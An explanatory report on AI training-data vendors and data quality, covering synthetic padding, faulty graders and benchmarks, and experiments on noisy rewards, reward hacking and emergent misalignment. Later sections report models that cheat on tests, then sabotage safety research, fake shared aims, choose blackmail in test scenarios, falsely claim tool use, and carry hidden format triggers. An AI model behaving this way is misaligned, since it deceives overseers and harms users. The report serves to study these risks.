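In a column quoted by Z Finance, Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher with a doctorate from Cornell, writes that the many small data startups sell almost nothing but synthetic data, which a person glances at before delivery. She says a few leading firms do hire experts, though nearly every startup boasts of secret know-how. Records of a model using a browser or a computer cost next to nothing to produce, and she says most tiny vendors make them on free personal accounts.

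Su is a named specialist, but Z Finance gives no count of the vendors or datasets behind her claim. Other people in the business describe a similar market. In 钛媒体's interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, 何允中, who is responsible for post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, mentions both synthetic-data startups and workshops of a few people. He works for a large competitor, and he doesn't say that the small firms deceive anyone. At recent industry meetings, some founders admitted to Z Finance's sources that they had no special technology. They were trying the business for six months, at almost no cost, while developers had money to spend, so they had very little future business to protect.

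Even if Su is right about most small vendors, most of the data on the market could still come from people. A hundred startups that each sold $5 million of synthetic data a year would together bring in $500 million, a quarter of Mercor's annualized revenue.

A low production cost doesn't make the data worthless either. If a model books a flight in a simulated browser and a reliable grader confirms the booking, the record is a correct example whether it cost ten cents or a hundred dollars. Vendors can add value by choosing tasks that are difficult for the buyer's model and discarding failed attempts. A person who only glances at each record does neither very well, and Su's description suggests that many buyers pay for little more than that.

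Su also says that vendors create demand by publishing a benchmark (a standard test for models) on which existing models do badly. They then sell data to developers who are worried about their scores. The lower the scores, she says, the easier it is to find customers. Z Finance adds that some of these tests are hard because of flaws such as ambiguous questions or graders that reject valid solutions the vendor hadn't thought of. A developer that trains on data matching these tests may raise its score without making its model more useful.

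### How common is it?

The case reports show that vendors receive and sell AI-written and padded work, even when buyers pay for experts. They also show some of the ways this happens, but not how often. Reporters hear from dismissed contractors and from traders worried about falling prices, but rarely about orders that competent experts completed on time, which makes bad data look more common than it is. However, buyers may never discover successful padding, which makes bad data look rarer. Nobody knows which bias is larger. A good estimate would require random samples from many vendors' deliveries, checked by people who can tell good work from bad.

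## Interviews and audits: what buyers find when they check

AI developers rarely publish what they find when they check the data they buy, so outsiders have to rely on interviews with people in the trade and audits of public datasets that resemble vendors' products. These sources reveal many faults, some in work that several experts had approved. But they don't give an error rate for the whole market, because the people interviewed have interests of their own and auditors tend to look where they already suspect a problem.

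### Complaints from both sides

By early 2026, Barber and Denain had questioned 18 people at environment startups, young AI companies and leading developers, half in calls and half in writing. Reward hacking was the quality problem that interviewees raised most consistently, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program can look up a human programmer's repair if the vendor leaves the program's later history among the files. One founder said that checking for such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

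The researcher who complained about useless copies of websites said that vendors have an AI model write the sites and then sell them without fixing the bugs.

Growth makes quality harder to control. One founder called this the main bottleneck in the business, and said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. The researcher who worried about contractors using chatbots said that people who can supervise the work are scarce. Another founder said the main thing large vendors offer is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a project quickly. But a vendor that hires 200 contractors in a week must also check the work of 200 new people.

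These people have financial interests in what they say. A founder who sells carefully made tasks gains if customers believe that careful work is difficult, and a buyer who complains may get a better price. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that contractors can't make the data that models need next and that full-time specialists must make it. They run the environment vendor Mechanize, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Still, buyers and sellers described similar problems to Barber and Denain, which is somewhat reassuring because a founder gains little by admitting that vendors struggle to keep up quality as they grow.

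### What makes a task sound

A sound task needs a grader that the model can't cheat and a pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) above zero and below 100%.

When a model's pass rate on a task is zero, the task may be very hard, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the grader expects the wrong answer. More attempts don't always show which, because a model can fail 64 times in a row at a task it occasionally solves.

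One founder's solution was a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the answer. If they succeed, the task is possible, and the buyer can keep it for later in training, when the model may have improved enough to learn from it. For this reason, an interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

A four-hour blind solve costs $300 to $600 at Data Annotation's specialist rates, which is more than the cheapest tasks sell for. A vendor that sells tasks for $200 almost certainly isn't paying for blind solves.

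A grader can be faulty even when the pass rate is a healthy-looking 30%, because the model may have cheated in every successful attempt, so somebody has to read those attempts. Legitimate solutions can also differ in quality. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task will pass its tests, although some are much better designed than others.

### Faults that a demonstration wouldn't reveal

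A vendor's broken environment can ruin a whole training run, according to Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (June 2026). Auriel W has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and has read thousands of records of models' attempts at tasks.

One of the faults on Auriel W's list involves a model learning to do sales work. Its environment contains an imitation customer database, which returns records from several minutes ago when it is busy. An attempt might go like this:

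1. A customer agrees to a meeting, and the model correctly moves the customer's record to the next stage of the sale.
2. The model reads the record again. The database returns the old version, so the change seems to have failed.
3. The model sends the customer another invitation.
4. The grader penalizes the model for bothering a customer who had already agreed.
5. Training makes the model less likely to move customers forward.

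Each of the model's decisions was reasonable given the information available to it. Auriel W says the model ends up sending routine emails to keep customers interested and avoiding the rest of the sales process.

This fault appears only under heavy use. A buyer who tries ten tasks in the environment by hand will find nothing wrong, but a training run may make thousands of attempts at once. Even expert inspectors would therefore miss the fault with the kind of spot checks that work for written answers. The buyer has to run the environment at full load and compare what the database returned with what it should have returned. Other faults on the list are just as hard to see in a demonstration. For example, some environments don't reset completely, so the model gets credit or blame for something that happened in an earlier attempt.

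Auriel W advises fixing the environment before anything else if it causes more than 5% of attempts to fail. Even 5% seems high for difficult tasks. At that rate, the environment would spoil about three of every 64 attempts on average. If the model can solve the task only 2% of the time, those 64 attempts would include about one real success, and a fault would have a good chance of distorting what the model learns.

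硅星人Pro heard that far fewer teams now have trouble with system failures, which last year often stopped models from finishing tasks, or with environments crashing when many tasks ran at once. Auriel W's post covers only bad environments and doesn't count how many vendors sell them.

### A coding dataset that experts had already checked

Public datasets can stand in for private ones because outsiders can inspect them. Each of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified has the same parts as a vendor's coding task. The model gets a code base and a bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The grader is a set of hidden tests, and the model's repair has to pass all of them.

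OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up an older set of coding problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 problems materially faulty.

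| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 | The tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions |
| Tests check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 | The original programmer fixed three bugs at once; the description covers one, but the tests cover all three |
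| Other | 5.1% | 7 | |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | |

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample. A test that rejects correct repairs makes models fail, so problems with this fault were much more likely to end up in the audit. 硅星人Pro reports the 59.4% as the result of a spot check, which makes it sound like an estimate for the whole set. If none of the other 362 problems were faulty, the share for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or 16%.

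The true share is probably higher than 16%. The bugs and their repairs are public, and some were in models' training data. A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case its reasoning included an unstated setting that the tests required, which it seemed to have memorized from the software's history. If o3 had also memorized some repairs, it could have solved faulty problems consistently, and the audit would have missed them.

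The audit would also tend to miss tests that are too easy to pass, because models appear to succeed on those problems, so nobody had a reason to look at them. Barber and Denain's interviewees most feared this kind of flaw, a grader that accepts bad work.

A blind solve, in which an engineer attempts the problem without seeing the original repair, would probably have exposed both faults in the table. The engineer would be unlikely to name a function "get_annotation" or to fix two bugs that nobody had mentioned. Reading a problem alongside its official solution makes it easier to overlook what the description leaves out.

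Vendors' tasks could be better than SWE-bench's because a vendor can write the description and the tests together, while SWE-bench used tests that programmers had written for their own purposes. But few vendors can afford so much checking. Three reviews per problem had not been enough, and six one-hour reviews at $100 an hour would add $600 to the cost of a task.

### How prizes can select wrong answers

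Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects, published in 2025. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions. Based on published research, it judged about 29% of those answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

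The way the organizers collected the questions helps explain this. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool for people who submitted questions. The organizers rejected any question that existing AI models answered correctly. Human reviewers then judged the rest, but didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than about five minutes.

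A model "fails" a question whenever its answer differs from the official one, even if the official answer is wrong. The filter therefore lets through nearly every mistake, but only a small part of the good questions. The share of wrong answers among the questions that get through is

w × m / (w × m + (1 − w) × f)

Here w is the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, m is the chance that models fail such a question, and f is the chance that they fail a question whose official answer is right. Suppose 5% of submissions have wrong answers, and models fail 95% of these and 10% of the rest. Then a third of the questions that get through have wrong answers. If models improve and fail only 5% of the questions with right answers, the share rises to half.

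This can happen without any cheating. A question with an honest mistake in it wins a prize as easily as a hard question does, unless a reviewer notices the mistake. A developer that buys only tasks its own model fails can have the same problem. As the model improves, a growing share of the tasks it still fails will be broken ones, so the developer needs to spend more on blind solves.

Estimates of how many questions are flawed vary. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions, and a later recheck in biology, chemistry and health put disagreement at about 18%, below FutureHouse's 29%. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used outside experts and AI models to check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

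More than 27% of the official answers may have been right, because Zhai and colleagues set a strict standard and counted unclear notation as a defect, as well as wrong answers. They also tested eight models on the original and revised versions. Scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all the improvement came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test. That estimate may be a little high, because AI models helped check the answers and suggest repairs, which could have pulled the new answers towards what models tend to say.

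The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the exam, have since refined it into a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, replaced the original exam with this set in its main index. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68%.

### Training with and without the data

A developer can also test a dataset by training on it. An ablation test works like this:

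1. The developer makes two copies of the same model.
2. It trains one copy on its usual data plus the vendor's batch. It trains the other on the usual data alone, or with other data of the same size in place of the batch.
3. It keeps everything else the same, including the amount of computing if possible.
4. It compares the two copies on questions that neither has seen.

This measures what the developer cares about, and it can catch faults that no reader would notice. 硅星人Pro describes a team that divided its model's work into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 fields of use. The researchers add data for one ability at a time, change the proportions, and test which abilities improve.

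Small improvements are hard to measure, however. If both copies answer about 60% of N questions correctly, the typical random error in the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / N)

With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two copies' scores is 3.1 percentage points, so an apparent gain of two points could easily be luck. A two-point gain would need about 4,600 questions to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the copies question by question reduces that number, but training is also partly random, so a careful developer repeats the whole experiment several times.

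Developers don't publish what this test costs, but Mechanize's estimate of computing costs allows a rough calculation. At $480 per task for each training run, a run on 1,000 tasks costs $480,000. Two runs, one with the vendor's tasks and one with other tasks in their place, cost $960,000. If the vendor charges $500 a task, the test costs nearly twice as much as the data. The true cost may be well below these list prices, and a developer that was going to train on the batch anyway pays extra only for the run without it. Even so, the test is too expensive to repeat for every small delivery.

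Many buyers use simpler checks. Z Finance reports that Chinese developers often judge data by eye or try it on a very small model, and that one company may find a batch useful while another finds it useless. Competent buyers could disagree for several reasons, so these differences don't prove that the tests are worthless.

One reason buyers disagree about the same data is that their models differ in ability. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 reinforcement learning tasks, and a stronger model solves each task in 5% of attempts while a weaker one solves it in 0.1%. In 64 attempts per task, the stronger model will succeed at least once on about 96% of the tasks, and the weaker one on about 6%. The first developer will find that its model learns from nearly the whole batch, while the second will think that about 940 of the tasks are broken. For the same reason, a buyer who tests hard tasks on a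 very small model can end up rejecting good ones. Vendors who know that buyers do this have a reason to make their tasks easier.

The buyers may also own different data already, and a batch adds less for a developer whose earlier purchases overlap with it.

The rest may be chance. Suppose a batch really improves two developers' models by one point, and each developer tests it with 500 questions. Because of random error, each has a 37% chance of seeing no gain or a loss, and there is a 47% chance that only one of them will see an improvement.

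### Blacklists

硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on their data purchases, run ablation tests and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be bad. Z Finance describes developers testing one vendor after another and permanently excluding the bad ones. Z Finance relies on 硅星人's reporting for other parts of its article, so the two accounts may not be independent.

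The threat of permanent exclusion works best when the test is accurate. A developer that blacklisted vendors based on a single 500-question test would wrongly exclude more than a third of the vendors whose data improves its model by one point. If good vendors are nearly as likely to be excluded as bad ones, careful work does little to protect them. Repeating the test would make the threat fairer and more effective, but it would also multiply the cost.

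Test results can also come too late. People in the trade told Z Finance that developers sometimes change what they want every month, so by the time a test shows that last month's medical data was poor, the vendor may be selling voice recordings.

Personal connections may protect vendors too. Several people in the business told Z Finance that a data company's real advantage over its rivals is knowing the people who control the budgets. Those contacts tell a vendor what a developer will need before its competitors hear about it. A buyer who places orders with friends may be slow to blacklist them. According to Z Finance, Alibaba now gives more say over purchases to its core model researchers, who will have to train models on the data.

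## Training experiments: what wrong labels and faulty graders do to a model

Researchers have put known mistakes into training data and measured the results, which range from slightly slower learning to a chatbot that recommends robbing banks. The kind of mistake mattered more than the number, so a vendor's error rate only roughly predicts the harm its data will do.

### Random and systematic mistakes

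Suppose a vendor labels 1,000 contract clauses as enforceable or unenforceable and gets 200 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, similar clauses will mostly have the right label. Wrong labels have about a 6% chance of outnumbering right ones among five similar clauses, and about a 1 in 2,700 chance among 25. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of clause will therefore be right almost every time, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong.

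But if the vendor's instructions misstate the law on non-compete clauses, and all 200 mistakes are about these clauses, the model learns to get them wrong, even though the error rate is still 20%. Buying more data from the same vendor would reinforce the mistake. Hurried workers probably scatter their mistakes across topics, while a chatbot used to pad the dataset may repeat the same one thousands of times.

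Some errors are normal even in respected datasets. Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting or removing the errors didn't change how models ranked.

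In reinforcement learning, random mistakes by the grader weaken the signal. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A correct attempt then earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so the gap between them is 0.8 instead of 1. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts accepted) − (share of correct attempts rejected)

In theory, learning slows as J falls and stops when J reaches zero. Below zero, the model gets worse because the grader rewards wrong attempts more often than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by flipping grades at random while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 programming problems. With perfect grading, the model solved 20.8% of test problems on the first try. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that with J at 0.3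 it solved 16.0% when the grader's mistakes were mostly rejecting correct attempts and 14.6% when they were mostly accepting wrong ones.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in grading. When Lv and colleagues reversed the grades on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the grades were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4.

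### Random rewards that seemed to work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized version of Qwen, with five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with all five, which briefly made it seem that correct answers hardly mattered.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
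| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Grading answers by coin flip can't teach a model mathematics, but it can strengthen a habit the model already has. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with coin-flip grades, up to 96% of its answers contained code. Even without this training, making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

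Shao and colleagues trace the effect of coin-flip rewards to clipping, a standard limit on how much one training step can change the model. They show that clipping makes the model's already likely behaviour slightly more likely, even when the rewards contain no information. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse.

The gains mostly didn't carry over to other families of models. Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with coin flips and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did much worse on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's training data was collected. The four substitutes for correct answers changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and training with correct answers clearly helped more.

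The model may also have memorized part of MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model's developers acknowledge possible contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. It improved steadily with correct rewards, learned erratically with random or wrong ones, and quickly collapsed with reversed ones.

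Researchers still disagree about the explanation, and memorization is probably only part of it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of text, with coin flips as rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that the instruction brought out an ability the model already had, and that some of the random updates then strengthened it.

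### Training on answers that were really wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the answers that *Spurious Rewards* treated as wrong and found that eight were correct. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the official solution listed only one. In others the software failed to recognize the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, another AI judge and checks by hand to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

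After training on these wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the official answers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training.

The model trained with wrong answers still did better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a problem, but it solved fewer problems when both had several attempts. Training had made it more consistent at giving answers it was already likely to give, but had not taught it to solve new problems.

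The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, which made them easy to learn. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on average from them than from correct answers. A vendor that pads a dataset with answers from a similar chatbot could cause the same problem, since the developer's model may already tend to make the same mistakes.

Real mistakes by people also harm models. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a public dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries. They found mistakes in 372 (62%) and corrected them, with one person proposing each correction and another checking it. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected tasks than when trained on the originals.

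Correcting the data worked better than using algorithms designed for unreliable data. When half the mathematics answers were wrong, five alternatives to the basic training method scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than the basic method did with correct answers.

The evidence now favours the view that correct answers matter. Random rewards mainly bring out abilities a model already has, whereas developers buy data to teach it new ones. But most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from one family of models, Qwen. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used it.

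A small share of wrong answers also does limited damage. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, having 10% of the answers wrong lowered scores by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 9.8 points when all were wrong. A developer comparing two models on only 500 questions would probably not notice a 1.5-point loss, since chance alone often produces a larger difference.

### Graders that a model can learn to fool

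A grader that accepts certain wrong answers can do much more harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect grader, their accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then made the grader accept any answer that contained a particular word.

When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and otherwise did mostly sensible arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped rising at 64%, because almost every answer earned the reward and there was little left to learn from. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%. The model wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output.

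An error rate measured before training would not have predicted this. Suppose the untrained model uses the word "python" in 5% of its answers. At first, the grader will wrongly accept at most 5% of answers, so a buyer who checks 100 grades will find about five mistakes or fewer. But the grader rewards every answer that contains the word, so training makes these answers more common until nearly every answer contains it.

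In another test, the grader accepted answers that were close to the right number. Training stalled but didn't collapse. Egashira and colleagues then had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right number. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse, perhaps because they learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful. When the grader rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. But a model can't work around every such fault. If a grader rejects all correct answers to tax questions, for example, the model can't learn about tax from it.

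The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was that tests rejected correct fixes. Such tests waste computing power and leave gaps in what a model learns, but they are less likely to teach it bad habits than tests that accept broken fixes. Barber and Denain's interviewees were therefore probably right to worry most about graders that accept bad work.

Gaps in a test don't always lead a model to cheat. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, programming tests that let some wrong code through raised the model's training score by about 8 points but barely changed its accuracy on other problems. Even after 800 steps, the model hadn't learned to exploit the gaps. By contrast, when an AI judge approved certain meaningless phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". When another AI judge accepted blank answers, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the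 model stopped writing anything.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most important factor is whether the model can find the fault and reproduce it. That depends partly on the model, so a training environment that worked well for last year's model could fail with a stronger one.

If a reliable grader is too expensive to use all the time, developers can still limit the damage by using it for some training steps. Using a perfect grader in one step out of ten was enough to get training past the point where it had stalled, though in the "python" case Egashira and colleagues had to use it in every other step. Some repairs are also cheap. An automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, while a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

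### Bad advice that changes a model's character

Wrong training data can also affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they used secure code, or when the request said the insecure code was for teaching, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

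*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with other subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 unrelated questions. Correct answers caused no misalignment, but wrong answers did in every field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

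Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for buyers because an inspector is more likely to miss a subtle error than an obvious one, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

A possible explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters from the text they first train on, including unpleasant ones. Training on bad advice would then strengthen a character who gives such advice, along with its other traits. To test this, Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns. One pattern was strongest in text by or about morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

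Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice, the model became misaligned in several fields. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Some of the misaligned models' reasoning described a "bad boy" persona.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A grader can cause misalignment without rewarding bad advice. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks whose graders could be fooled. After learning to cheat, the models also sabotaged safety research, pretended to share their developers' aims and reasoned about harmful goals.

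In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test questions and returning the expected answers. Its instructions included hints about these tricks. Training took 24 steps, and by the end, the runs that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

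The researchers then tested the models in invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing software that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The overall score averaged these two results and eight ratings from an AI auditor. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, and it stayed low when Jose and Stastny fixed the loopholes.

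Buyers could create similar conditions by accident. If a task's tests are wrong, every honest attempt fails, and the model learns only to cheat from that task if an attempt passes by cheating. Impossible tasks are therefore more dangerous when the grader is also easy to fool. But Jose and Stastny told the model how to cheat, which a vendor wouldn't normally do.

Cheating can also have milder effects. OpenAI trained a model from the o3-mini family with a grader that didn't detect when the model changed the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but the cheating model was more likely to falsely claim it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

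The remedy that worked most reliably in Anthropic's experiments was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated, but cheating no longer implied that it was the sort of model that breaks rules, so it didn't learn to misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny confirmed that this works for Llama-3.3-70B, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit with the models they tested.

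Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before training it to cheat. They had AI models write about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. Llama then described reward hacking approvingly, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated views may therefore be a poor test of whether synthetic documents have worked.

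### When most of the data is sound

Most of these experiments used data in which every example was faulty. A real developer mixes purchases from several vendors with its own data, and most of the examples are presumably sound. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, each totaling 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code answers were insecure. The two experiments tested only a few proportions, so the true thresholds could be somewhat lower.

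Good data can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned, and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that copy still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

This recovery may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when told to format its answer as a Python string, as in the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time. Some misalignment appeared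 even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a bored person on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a bored person on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Adding good data afterwards reduced misalignment but did not remove it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. Telling a model during training that bad behaviour is acceptable can also leave a trigger. In several of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, misalignment returned when similar wording appeared again, even in a harmless instruction.

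These results matter for purchased data because a vendor's examples often share a format or subject. If one vendor's medical data is bad, the model could behave well in most conversations but badly in medical ones, and general safety tests might miss the problem. To catch it, the developer would have to test the model with prompts that resemble each vendor's data.

However, ordinary mistakes by human experts are probably much less dangerous. Dubiński and colleagues used poisonous recipes and hidden security holes, which suggest malice as well as carelessness. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on people's natural mistakes, including bad answers to mathematics questions and vulnerable code from real programs. As long as the model still wrote coherently, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The "toxic" pattern inside the model stayed fairly inactive. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes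 may be similarly harmless in this respect, but these experiments didn't test them.

The evidence on how mixed data affects ordinary professional skill is less reliable. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers in coding, finance, health and law. They recommend that at least half of the data be correct, but they contradict themselves about smaller shares of wrong answers, writing in the summary that 10 to 25% "dramatically degrade" performance and in the results section that the effect is insignificant. They also used the original GPT-4o in place of a model trained on entirely correct data, so any harm from the extra training itself could be mistaken for harm from the wrong answers. Two of them work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and benefits if buyers fear errors.

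A small share of cheating in training data may do more harm than a small share of honest mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on records of solved programming tasks, of which only 1.2% involved cheating, according to Gupta and Joshi. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Selecting records whose solutions really worked, rather than records that had passed the grader, prevented the problem.

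## Training experiments: when AI-generated data helps and when it degrades models

A chatbot can write 100,000 correct answers that cover far fewer subjects and styles than people's answers would, and a model trained on them may become less varied too. In some experiments, this loss builds up as models train on one another's output, a process called model collapse. Developers can usually prevent severe collapse by keeping human-written data in the training set. Well-made AI-generated text can also make training several times faster.

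### How repeated training loses variety

A small statistical example shows how collapse works. Suppose somebody measures the lengths of n human-written answers, fits a normal distribution to them, draws n new lengths from that distribution, throws the old ones away and fits again. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. The next generation starts from this lower variance and shrinks it again. After g generations, the expected variance as a share of the original is

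(1 − 1/n)^g

With 100 answers, that is 99% after one generation and 37% after 100.

Statisticians often correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Most runs still lose variety. The median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of the original, but a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

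Now suppose each generation adds its n new lengths to the old ones instead of replacing them. In generation k, the new batch makes up 1/k of the pool, so a random error in the batch's mean moves the pool's mean only 1/k as far. The loss of variance depends on the square of that distance, so the expected share that survives g generations is

(1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/(4n)) × (1 − 1/(9n)) × … × (1 − 1/(g²n))

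With n = 100, this stays above about 98% however long the process continues, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Rare material is the most likely to be lost. If one answer in 1,000 is about maritime law, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. If a sample with none then replaces all other training data, later generations of models cannot recover the subject.

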